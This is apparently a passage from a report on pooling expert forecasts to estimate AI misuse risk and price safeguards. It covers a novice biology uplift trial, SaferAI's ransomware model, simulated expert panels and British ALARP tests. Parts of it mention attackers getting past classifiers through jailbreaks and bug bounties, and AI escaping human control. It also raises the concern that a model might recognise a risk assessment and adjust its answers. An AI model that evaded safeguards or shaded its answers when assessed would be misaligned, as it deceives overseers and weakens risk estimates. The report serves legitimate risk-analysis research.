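The first row is the middle reviewer's distribution. It would be the same if all eleven reviewers agreed with that person, or if the highest and lowest medians were a million times apart. The linear pool's mean is about two and a half times as high. With a panel that disagrees as sharply as Righetti's did on some inputs, a linear pool would almost certainly give a wider range than the published 0.1 to 3.3 per cent. Taking the median of each percentile does not always give the narrower range, though.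 The linear pool can be slightly narrower when the reviewers agree about the centre and most of them are very unsure, because it also includes the few who are confident.

### A trial that tested the forecasters

Both studies depend on how much language models help people who have no laboratory training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on a series of laboratory tasks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of the time. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the help that a classifier is meant to block.

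The main test had three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6 per cent) completed all three, compared with four of the 77 who also had language models (5.2 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval includes models multiplying the success rate by anything from about 0.25 to 2.6. People with models got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the effect could also have been zero.

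If models gave novices no help, a classifier on those models would remove almost none of the risk from novices, however well it worked. That conclusion applies only to novices and the models of mid-2025, and the trial did not test whether models help experts. One of the trial's organisers warns in a METR post (2026) that such a trial may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools. For instance, 40 per cent of participants with models never showed them an image.

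Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

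The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. Chance can explain why the forecasts were too high for novices with only the internet, but not for novices with models. If the true success rate with only the internet were 12 per cent, five or fewer of 76 novices would still succeed about 9 per cent of the time. If the true rate with models were 27 per cent, four or fewer of 77 would succeed less than once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16 per cent, this would happen only about once in 300 trials.

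### Twelve questions as seed questions

Once the answers to twelve questions about the trial were known, the institute scored the forecasters on them, using a rule that rewards percentiles for being accurate and informative. These questions can serve as seed questions, as in Cooke's classical model. The best-scoring fifth were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. All 77 forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage.

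| Chance of an outbreak in 2028 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 0.005% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Best-scoring 15 | 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.725% |

Keeping only the best scorers would lower the median by 40 per cent. That is small compared with the spread of the answers, as the upper quartile of all 77 is 200 times the lower one. The change could also be due to chance. With 15 people, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the median is about as wide as the gap between the quartiles, so it runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.7 per cent and includes the full panel's 0.3 per cent. The institute describes the differences between more and less accurate forecasters as small.

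The medians do not show what weighting would do to the mean, but the quartiles give a lower limit for it. Among all 77, the lowest quarter of answers cannot be below zero. The next quarter are at least 0.005 per cent, the third at least 0.3 per cent and the highest at least 1 per cent. So

mean ≥ (0 + 0.005 + 0.3 + 1) / 4 = 0.33 per cent

The mean could be that low only if everyone in the top quarter had said almost exactly 1 per cent. A single answer of 20 per cent among them would have added a quarter of a percentage point to the mean. By the same calculation, the best scorers' mean is at least 0.23 per cent. The quartiles set no useful upper limit on either group's mean, so the best scorers' mean could be higher than the full panel's, even though their median is lower.

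A logarithmic pool would probably give a result below the median, because on a logarithmic scale the low answers lie farther from the median than the high ones. The lower quartile is one-sixtieth of the median, while the upper quartile is only about three times the median. Someone who wants to report a low or a high risk can therefore get either from the same 77 answers by choosing how to pool them.

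### Whether skill at predicting the trial carries over

All twelve questions concerned a single trial, in which novices did worse than most people expected. Anyone inclined to guess low would have done well on many of them at once, as with the correlated seed questions that Calleo simulated. Such a person might also give low probabilities to outbreaks, for reasons unrelated to skill. If novices had instead done better than expected, a different fifth of the panel would have scored best, and its median outbreak risk might have been above 0.3 per cent.

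Other tests have favoured different forecasters. Those who expected fast AI progress scored better on the 2022 tournament's questions about it, and would also score better on a question about when models would match the virologists. Models have done better than most forecasters expected on written tests, but worse than expected when novices used them in the laboratory. Using only one kind of question therefore partly determines which side gets more weight, so a fairer set would include both.

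The trial also tests only one part of the path to an outbreak. Righetti considers the evidence weakest on how many people would try and on whether an attempt could start an epidemic, and the trial measures neither. An expert could predict novices' success perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about how many people want to cause an epidemic. Distinguishing between success rates of 5 and 27 per cent is also a different skill from distinguishing between risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no significant link to long-term estimates of risk.

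The forecasters did think that such trials bear on outbreak risk. When the institute asked them to suppose a later trial found 25 per cent success with models and 5 per cent without, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. At 50 per cent success with models, it rose to 1.3 per cent. Their estimate of the risk rose more slowly than laboratory success, as one would expect if other obstacles remain.

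A safeguard that cut novices' success from 25 back to 5 per cent would probably remove less than 0.4 points of risk a year, unless every other developer had an equally good one. The 0.4 points reflect what forecasters would infer from a trial result, including what they would infer about rival models, models that anyone can download and how much AI helps experts. A classifier on one company's model would change none of those things.

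### Why the later estimates were closer together

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the individual estimates moved closer together.

Forecasters may have changed their estimates because of the trial's results or because they saw other people's forecasts. Of the 65 forecasters, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. Among the 15 who best predicted the trial's results, six lowered their estimates, eight kept them and one raised them. The share who lowered their estimates was 40 per cent in both the whole group and the top 15. If surprise at the results had been the main cause, the best predictors should have had less reason to change. This fits the idea that some forecasters were influenced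 by other people's forecasts, but it is weak evidence, because 15 people is a small group and even the best predictors may have been somewhat surprised. The nine who raised their estimates also fit this idea, because most of their colleagues had found the trial reassuring.

A linear pool of the new answers will be narrower than before, but perhaps only part of that narrowing comes from the trial.

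Readers can easily mistake agreement among forecasters for certainty. When the forecasters made new predictions of what share of people with language models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, half gave answers between 6 and 7.5 per cent. This narrow range shows that their best guesses were similar, probably because they all started from the 5.2 per cent they had just seen. They cannot have meant that the result would almost certainly fall within it. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7 per cent, the result for a group of 77 people would fall in that range only if exactly five succeeded, and the chance of that is about 18 per cent.

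### Seed questions about the safeguards themselves

None of these questions tests whether an expert understands safeguards. An expert can know a lot about novices in laboratories but very little about how hard it is to get past a classifier. Suitable questions should become easier to write if developers publish more test results. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an association of AI companies, developers have committed to validating and sharing their safeguards against biological misuse.

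| Possible seed question | What it would test | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| In a red-team exercise, where hired testers attack a safeguard, what share of attempts will succeed? | Knowledge of how strong the safeguard is | Whether real attackers resemble the testers |
| Will anyone claim a bug bounty, a reward for finding a way past the safeguard, by a given date? | Judgement of what skilled outsiders can do | Attackers who would rather keep a method than sell it |
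| What share of suspicious test orders will DNA suppliers refuse? | Knowledge of the other half of the package | Whether attackers have other routes |
| How many misuse attempts will a company report next year? | Judgement of how often people try | Attempts that the company does not notice or disclose |
| In a laboratory trial, how many novices will succeed with the safeguard on, and how many with it off? | Judgement of how much help the safeguard takes away | Experts, and attackers who switch models |

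The fourth question is the only one that relates to how many people attempt misuse, an input that Righetti's model requires but for which there is little evidence. Kaelber (2026) reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. A panel could predict the number in the company's next report. But that number would be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more people try or if the company gets better at catching them. An expert might also predict it well just by knowing how the company usually discloses cases.

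Questions about red-team results and bug bounties have clearer answers, but those answers depend heavily on the details of the test. A safeguard that withstands a week of attacks for a small reward might fail within a day for a large one, so the question has to state the reward, the time allowed and what counts as success. A single new jailbreak could change the answers to several questions about the same classifier, so questions about different safeguards at different companies would be more independent. Developers often know their own results before anyone else, so an analyst would have to collect forecasts before the tests or leave the developer's staff out of the scoring.

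The laboratory trial in the last row would come closest to measuring the quantity an analyst wants. It would need the groups from the 2025 trial plus one more, whose participants would use the same models with the classifiers on. METR says in its post that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place, and proposes running trials about twice a year, which would also give forecasters new questions. In 2025 the extra group would have shown no effect of the classifiers, because novices did no better on the main test with unprotected models than with the internet alone, which left no measured benefit to remove. The comparison becomes useful when models start to help. If they raised novices' success from 5 to 20 per cent and a classifier brought it back to 5, groups of the same size would probably be large enough to detect the difference.

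## AI-assisted ransomware: combining experts before or after the risk model is run

When a risk model breaks an attack into steps, as Righetti's does, experts can estimate each step and a computer can work out the total. The analyst can either average the experts' answers to each question and run the model once on the averages, or run the model separately on each expert's answers and pool the results. The two methods can give totals that differ severalfold, and a model of AI-assisted ransomware shows why.

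### What the nine experts estimated

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe. The attacks range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, in which criminals break into a small company's network, steal and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom. The model multiplies four factors:

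expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to complete a series of steps, such as getting into the network and then moving from one machine to others, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step. The experts estimated each of these chances assuming the attacker had completed the step before.

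Murray and colleagues first set a baseline for attacks without AI, using incident data, case studies and an expert's review. They then asked experts how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve a given hacking task and every easier one. The tasks came from Cybench, which tests AI models on puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which tests them on real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty.

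Nine of the 43 specialists approached took part. They followed the IDEA protocol, answering alone before and after a group discussion. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that one model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work.

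### From answers to a distribution

The analysts turned each answer into a distribution by fitting a curve to it. For probabilities they used the beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and can lean either way. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they used the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b. It peaks at the expert's best guess m, and its mean is

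(a + 4m + b) / 6

A fitting program sets a and b to match the expert's range and stated confidence. If a is 10 attackers, m is 30 and b is 200, the mean is 55, nearly twice the best guess. An analyst who multiplied the experts' best guesses would therefore tend to get too low a total for skewed quantities like this one.

A PERT distribution gives zero probability to values above b. As in the sea-level study, the analysts' choice of curve helps determine the tail, here by cutting it off at b.

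The experts' answers also describe average damage, so the final distribution shows the uncertainty about damage in an average year, not how bad a single year could be. Murray and colleagues think damage per attack probably has a fat tail, which experts find hard to account for when estimating an average. If 999 attacks in 1,000 cost 1 million dollars and the other costs 10 billion, the average is about 11 million, but an expert who pictures an ordinary attack will say 1 million. This will probably make the total too low, according to the methodology paper, which recommends modelling extreme events separately.

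The analysts combined the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which. They then used a computer to simulate the total many times.

1. Pick one of the nine experts at random, with equal chances.
2. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's curves.
3. Calculate the annual damage from those values.
4. Repeat, and collect the results.

Because each simulated total uses a single expert's view throughout, the output is an equally weighted linear pool of nine complete risk models.

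### Why the order matters

Suppose two experts each estimate the chances, p₁ and p₂, that an attacker completes each of two steps. The table shows the results when the attacker has to complete both steps and when either one is enough. In the second case, the network calculates the chance of success as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), assuming the steps are independent.

| What the attacker needs | First expert's estimates | Second expert's estimates | Average of the experts' own results | Result from averaged steps |
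|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Both steps | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.065 |
| Either step | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Either step | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.445 |

In the top row, both experts think the attack has a 9 per cent chance of success and disagree only about which step is hard. Averaging their estimates for each step first gives 25 per cent, which neither expert believes. In the next row, one expert is more pessimistic about both steps, and averaging first roughly halves the result.

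When an attacker needs both steps, the gap is the covariance between the experts' answers:

average of x × y = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance is positive if experts who give high values for one factor tend to give high values for the other. That is likely on a panel about AI, since an expert who thinks AI will attract many more attackers may also think it will make each of them more successful. Averaging the experts' values before running the model then makes the total too low, and the shortfall tends to grow with the number of factors.

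Suppose expert S expects 10 attackers, 200 attempts each, a 1 per cent success rate and 0.5 million dollars of damage per success, which comes to 10 million dollars of damage a year. Expert T expects 40 attackers, 400 attempts each, a 2 per cent success rate and 1 million dollars per success, which comes to 320 million dollars a year.

| Method | Mean annual damage | Chance of 320 million dollars |
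|---|---|---|
| Run the model for each expert, then pool | $165 million | 50% |
| Draw each factor from a randomly chosen expert | $84 million | 6% |
| Average each factor, then run the model once | $84 million | 0% |

Mixing the experts' estimates factor by factor gives the same mean as averaging them first. It keeps some of the spread, but T's total now comes up only when the computer randomly picks T's estimate for all four factors.

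Geometric averages avoid the problem as long as the model only multiplies. The geometric mean of $10 million and $320 million is $57 million, and multiplying the geometric means of the four factors gives the same figure. An analyst who chooses geometric averages for this reason also accepts a total only a third as large as the linear pool's mean.

Keeping each expert's answers together is usually safer when the steps depend on one another. One expert may count evading antivirus software as part of getting in, and another as part of running the malicious program. Both experts' totals can be sensible, but mixing their answers could count that obstacle twice or leave it out. Mixing is easier to justify when the experts know different things. If S has spent years tracking criminal groups and T tests companies' defences, combining S's estimate of the number of attackers with T's estimate of their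 success rate may be better than using either expert's whole model.

SaferAI's procedure preserves the links between factors that come from differences between experts, but it leaves out most of the links that come from a single expert's uncertainty. Suppose an expert thinks AI is equally likely to help little or a lot. The expert gives each of two steps a 10 per cent chance of success if AI helps little and 90 per cent if it helps a lot. The chance of completing both steps is (0.01 + 0.81) / 2, or 41 per cent. Drawing the two steps independently gives 25 per cent. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by tying the estimates to a stated level of AI ability, but experts can still be unsure what that ability means in practice.

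The methodology paper gives another example: more criminals would presumably attempt an attack that succeeded more often. Modelling such links requires more estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have 45.

### A survey that mixed its respondents

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay widely discussed in the field, used the method in the middle row. Bates wrote it for a contest in which a charitable fund invited challenges to its estimates of AI risk. The essay gives a best estimate of 1.6 per cent for the risk of catastrophe from an AI system that escapes human control, and argues that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent.

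Bates started from a model by Joe Carlsmith in which six things all have to happen before a catastrophe, and asked 42 people for the probability of each. Bates then generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts, picking the answer to each question at random from all the respondents' answers, so a single forecast could combine six people's views.

The essay's main point is that high answers in a chain of this kind cannot offset a low one. Four answers of 60 per cent and one of 10 per cent multiply to 1.3 per cent, and a sixth answer of 100 per cent, the highest possible, leaves the product unchanged. About half the synthetic forecasts therefore came out below 3 per cent, and around one in twenty at 50 per cent or more.

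Mixing respondents' answers affects that spread. If some respondents were consistently worried and others consistently relaxed, keeping each person's answers together would have produced more very low and very high forecasts, and a higher ordinary mean. But the 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean of odds, which for small probabilities is almost the same whether or not the analyst keeps each person's answers together. The ordinary mean of the synthetic forecasts was just under 10 per cent, so most of the gap between the two figures comes from the choice of average.

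The geometric mean is hard to defend if the forecasts stand for possible states of the world, because the overall probability is then their ordinary mean, as it is for two experts who are equally likely to be right. The essay's own results show the problem. If one world in twenty has a risk of at least 50 per cent, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the essay's overall figure of 1.6 per cent. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining people's forecasts of a single probability, and the synthetic forecasts are an awkward mixture of possible worlds and people's forecasts.

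Another objection is that the model's structure biases its forecasts downward. Catastrophe occurs only if every step in the chain does, so a respondent who gives too low a figure for one step lowers every synthetic forecast that uses it. People who hesitate to give probabilities near 100 per cent, or who forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, will do this unintentionally. A model with several separate routes to catastrophe would have the opposite bias. Running the model on each respondent's full set of answers would not fix this, because every respondent answered questions about the same chain.

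Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different structures and averaging their results, much as weather forecasters do. They note that two models can give very different estimates of total damage and still rank safeguards in the same order, which may be enough to make a decision.

Bates puts less weight on the 1.6 per cent figure than on the distribution, and recommends spending more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. The objections to that figure don't undermine the advice. If a safeguard is worth its cost only in a high-risk world, it may be worth investigating which world we are in before buying it.

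### What the ransomware panel found

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the AI model in the question became more capable, while their estimates of success rates did not. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability cannot go above 1, whereas an expert can multiply the number of attackers by any factor. The tail of the total therefore depends largely on the quantities.

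The mean of the pooled total lay above the middle half of the distribution, so more than three-quarters of the simulated totals were below it. One very worried expert could cause this. If eight experts put the damage at $1 million and the ninth at $20 million, the mean is $3.1 million, and eight of the nine estimates are below it. Nine experts who agreed could also produce this result if they were all unsure enough. The mean of a lognormal distribution is above the 75th percentile when σ exceeds 1.35, and the three invented experts on the misuse classifier each had a σ of 1.40. An analyst would need each expert's total to tell which explanation is right.

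The experts also differed in how they judged their own uncertainty. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. To test whether experts did so, Murray and colleagues correlated each best guess's distance from the group's average with the width of the expert's range. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. Experts who were far from the group but gave narrow ranges would have had extra influence in a logarithmic pool, though not in SaferAI's linear one.

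A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert's value for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. A mistakenly low answer barely affects a linear pool's mean, but an equally careless high answer could dominate it.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

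### A ceiling on what a safeguard could remove

The risk model assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have got round its safeguards or modified an AI model that anyone can download. The added damage it calculates, or uplift, is therefore the most that a safeguard could remove by restricting access. The calculation does not show how much of that damage any real safeguard would remove. The estimates also hold companies' defences fixed, so the true maximum is lower if defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks by improving their security.

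Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the ceiling by one more factor, the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access, to estimate the risk removed. They left this factor out because attackers could still trick the best-protected models into helping. If AI adds $100 million a year to the damage, a safeguard that lowers the share of attackers with access from 100 to 70 per cent removes about $30 million of that. It removes less if the attackers who keep their access do the most harm.

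The order of pooling matters for this extra factor too. Suppose S thinks AI adds 10 million dollars of damage a year and that a safeguard would stop 80 per cent of it. T thinks AI adds 300 million, but that the safeguard would stop only 10 per cent because most of the damage comes from skilled groups that would get past it. The safeguard then removes 8 million dollars of damage by S's estimates and 30 million by T's, an average of 19 million. An analyst who averages the experts' inputs first multiplies 155 million by 45 per cent and gets about 70 million.

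If the safeguard costs 40 million a year, neither expert thinks it is worth the money, but averaging their inputs makes it appear worthwhile. This could easily happen if a company took its estimate of uplift from a panel of security researchers and its estimate of effectiveness from its own engineers. Asking the same people for both estimates would avoid the problem.

### Panels of simulated experts

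Nine people could not estimate all nine risk models, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the rest. They gave it five personas, each describing a security specialist with a particular background, and had it answer as each one. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. To test the method, they also ran it on the ransomware model.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were each 50 per cent too low, the total would be an eighth of the correct figure. If each were 70 per cent too low, the total would be about one thirty-seventh. The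 human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

The five personas also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. They may have agreed independently, or the language model may give roughly the same estimates whichever persona it adopts. The difference matters for the tail, because a linear pool of near-identical distributions is about as narrow as any one of them, however many personas are added. If A and C on the invented panel had agreed with B, for instance, the linear pool's chance of an effect above 1 per cent a year would have been 0.05 per cent instead of 1.7 per cent.

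In two of the nine models, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the AI systems of late 2025 would lower the risk. This was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder attackers. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which alone can lower a mean. For example, the earlier baseline of 10, 30 and 200 attackers has a mean of 55. A simulated expert who thinks AI will bring in more attackers might raise the best guess to 35 but set the maximum at 80, which lowers the mean to 38.

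The human experts' total had a heavier tail at higher levels of AI ability, as one would expect when they had less evidence to go on. The simulated experts' total did not show this pattern.

### Testing the simulated panels

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels on questions with known answers and then reran three studies of human experts. They again used five personas, mainly on two leading 2025 models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

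To test the panel on questions with known answers, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score on a hacking test and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. The correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three tests, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. Guessing the other systems' average score would have been off by 12 to 20 points. The two models had not simply memorised the answers, since they did much worse when asked to recall scores on one of the tests without any data.

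The panels were much worse at stating their uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the test. Their estimates were also much less accurate when Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the AI systems, which suggests that the panels relied on knowing how good each system was. Nobody knows this about systems that do not yet exist. On one test, the errors were largest when the hidden system was better than all the others, so that the panel had to extrapolate, as people estimating catastrophic risk nearly always do.

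When Lorenz and Fritz reran SaferAI's ransomware panel with simulated experts, the simulated experts' estimates were again close to the human experts' for probabilities but not for quantities. The table gives the median answers for an AI model that can solve the hardest task. The last row multiplies the two medians, as a rough guide to the number of attacks.

| | Baseline without AI | GPT-5.1 | Human experts | Claude Opus 4.1 |
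|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker a year | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |
| Attempts a year | 2,000 | 8,400 | 12,000 | 157,500 |

Language models therefore do not generally give low estimates. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates implied 13 times as many attempts as the human experts' did, and GPT-5.1's implied about 30 per cent fewer. Both panels cited the same obstacles, such as law enforcement, so reading their reasons would not have explained the gap.

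An analyst who ran the five personas on only one of the models would have seen them mostly agree and missed most of this disagreement. Across the whole ransomware study, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on the two models differed by 4.8. After the personas saw a summary of one another's answers, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first-round answers and the gaps between models rather than by the final spread. Pooling across models would widen the tail, but it would bring back the problem of the outlying expert, because Claude Opus 4.1's estimates would account for nearly all of the mean.

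The rerun also showed that the question about the average ransom was ambiguous. The experts' worksheet said that 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give 550,000 dollars on average. The human experts took the question to mean the average among victims who pay. Four of the five personas on each model instead multiplied the two figures and started from 165,000 dollars, the average across all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started within 6 per cent of 550,000 dollars.

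Before the rewording, one Claude persona had read the question as the human experts did and answered $575,000 for the easiest task. It then saw that the panel's average was $254,000, described itself as an outlier and cut its answer to $275,000. A simulated panel, like a human one, can lose a sound minority view when its holder defers to the group. Rerunning the ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, so an analyst can check for this problem cheaply and try several wordings before asking human experts anything.

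The panels can also revise their estimates when given new evidence, though it is harder to tell whether they revise them by the right amount. For the 2018 ice-sheet study, Lorenz and Fritz added two to five years of later observations, which showed the ice sheets losing ice at almost exactly their earlier trend. GPT-5.1's median for the rise in sea level by 2300 under strong warming then fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Evidence that melting has not sped up should lower the estimate somewhat, but so few years of it are weak support for cutting a projection for 2300 by a fifth. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the change is the right size.

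Jackson and colleagues are concerned that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being assessed, a problem that better accuracy on such tests would not remove. A model's training data shapes what it considers plausible, and a more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and adjust its answers. Policymakers may also trust human experts more, even where language models forecast equally well. Jackson and colleagues favour using simulated experts alongside human ones. For an AI safeguard, that could mean using simulated panels on several companies' models for the many routine inputs, and human experts for the few quantities that determine the tail.

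## The same safeguard priced under each way of pooling

The invented experts A, B and C disagree by a factor of 100 about how much risk a misuse classifier removes. To see how this affects a decision, suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and that the classifier costs its developer $900 million a year. This cost is set close to the linear pool's estimate of the benefit because the choice of pool matters most there.

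The expected annual benefit is the mean risk removed multiplied by the damage. For the linear pool, this is 0.000986 × $1 trillion, or $986 million. The last column shows the cost divided by the benefit. A figure below 1 means the classifier is worth more than it costs.

| Estimate used | Annual benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, mean | $986 million | 0.91 |
| Logarithmic pool, mean | $266 million | 3.4 |
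| Linear pool, median | $100 million | 9 |
| A alone | $27 million | 34 |
| B alone | $266 million | 3.4 |
| C alone | $2.66 billion | 0.34 |
| Linear pool, after A and C move halfway to B | $398 million | 2.3 |

The classifier passes a simple cost-benefit test under the linear pool and on C's estimate, but fails under every other pooling method and on the other experts' estimates. If discussion moved A and C halfway to B's estimate, the classifier would also fail under the linear pool.

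The two pools lead to different decisions only if the classifier costs between 266 and 986 million dollars a year. Both would justify using it at 200 million and rejecting it at 1.5 billion. The decision depends just as much on the assumed damage. If a catastrophe did 10 trillion dollars of damage, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large, and only A's estimate would still count against the classifier.

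### Gross disproportion

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which can mean taking a precaution that costs more than it is worth. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer can refuse a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, explains that the presumption favours the precaution, so the employer has to justify leaving it out. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not be.

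A disproportion factor turns this into arithmetic. It is how many times its expected benefit a safeguard may cost before an employer can refuse it as too expensive. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the regulator's views, gives the test as

costs / benefits > 1 × disproportion factor

and an employer may refuse a measure that meets it. HSE has no formula for the factor and wants inspectors to judge each case, but it does report some rules of thumb. They go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, and allow a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the October 2025 guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, repeats them.

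A factor of 2 changes none of the verdicts in the table. At 3, the classifier also passes under the linear pool after the discussion, but it still fails under the logarithmic pool, where passing requires a factor of 3.4. At 10, it passes on every row except A's. A large factor therefore removes most of the disagreement between pooling methods, at least for this panel and this cost.

But the factor depends on how large the risk is, which the experts also disagree about. Suppose A's view implies a low risk and a factor of 2, while C's implies a high risk and a factor of 10. The developer would then have to spend up to 53 million dollars a year if A is right and up to 26.6 billion if C is right, a 500-fold difference, even though their estimates of the benefit differ by a factor of 100.

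The result also depends on which summary of the distribution the factor multiplies. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of major hazards such as chemical plants, asks for "cautious best estimates", which could mean a median, a mean or something higher. In the linear pool the mean is almost ten times the median, so a regulator who allows a factor of 10 on the median will reach nearly the same verdicts as one who allows a factor of 1 on the mean. Applying a factor of 10 to the mean would require the developer to pay for a classifier costing up to 9.9 billion dollars a year. That might be the right policy for a catastrophe, but a regulator should choose it deliberately.

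Under the same guidance, wide uncertainty is a reason to act. According to the guidance, estimates of how often an accident happens can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a cost of twice the benefit may not differ meaningfully from a cost equal to it. Operators must adopt a measure at either ratio. If serious harm is plausible and the science is too uncertain to rule a measure out confidently on cost, inspectors are to apply the precautionary principle. Under that approach, C would need to offer evidence or a plausible account of how the harm could happen, without having to persuade the panel, and the developer would have to answer it.

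British practice would also change what the analyst asks A. A's estimate is low because A expects attackers to switch to another company's model. But HSE's inspectors look at the risk from an operator's own activities. When a measure shifts risk onto other people, they subtract that risk from the measure's benefit only to the extent that the operator controls it, and an AI developer does not control its rivals. If a regulator applied the same reasoning to AI, A would have to estimate how much risk the classifier removes from this developer's model, whatever attackers did next. That estimate could be far higher, even with the same beliefs about attackers.

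Costs would need similar care. ONR lets operators count lost profit as a cost, but it doesn't let them consider whether they can afford the measure. By analogy, a developer could count the subscriptions it loses when the classifier wrongly blocks a virologist, but probably not the delay to the virologist's research, which is outside its business. A government weighing the whole effect on society would want to count both.

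All this applies only to the hard cases. In most cases, HSE and ONR look for established good practice instead of a calculation, and neither accepts a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument. HSE thinks the calculation is most likely to help when there is no established practice to copy, as is often true of a new technology.

The test may soon change for the nuclear industry. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) recounts that a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court called it an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. In November 2025 a government taskforce recommended asking only whether a measure is proportionate. The UK government replied in March 2026 that the law did not define "grossly disproportionate" and that ministers would define it for the nuclear sector, if possible by the end of the year. By the autumn the work was behind schedule. *Government 'slow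 walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports a think tank's finding that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. If "proportionate" came to mean a factor near 1, the choice of pool would matter much more in cases like this one.

### The weight at which the verdict flips

Suppose the analyst weights the experts by their performance on seed questions, A scores too poorly to get any weight, and B and C share it. If C's weight is w, the classifier is worth its cost on a plain comparison when

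266(1 − w) + 2,664w > 900

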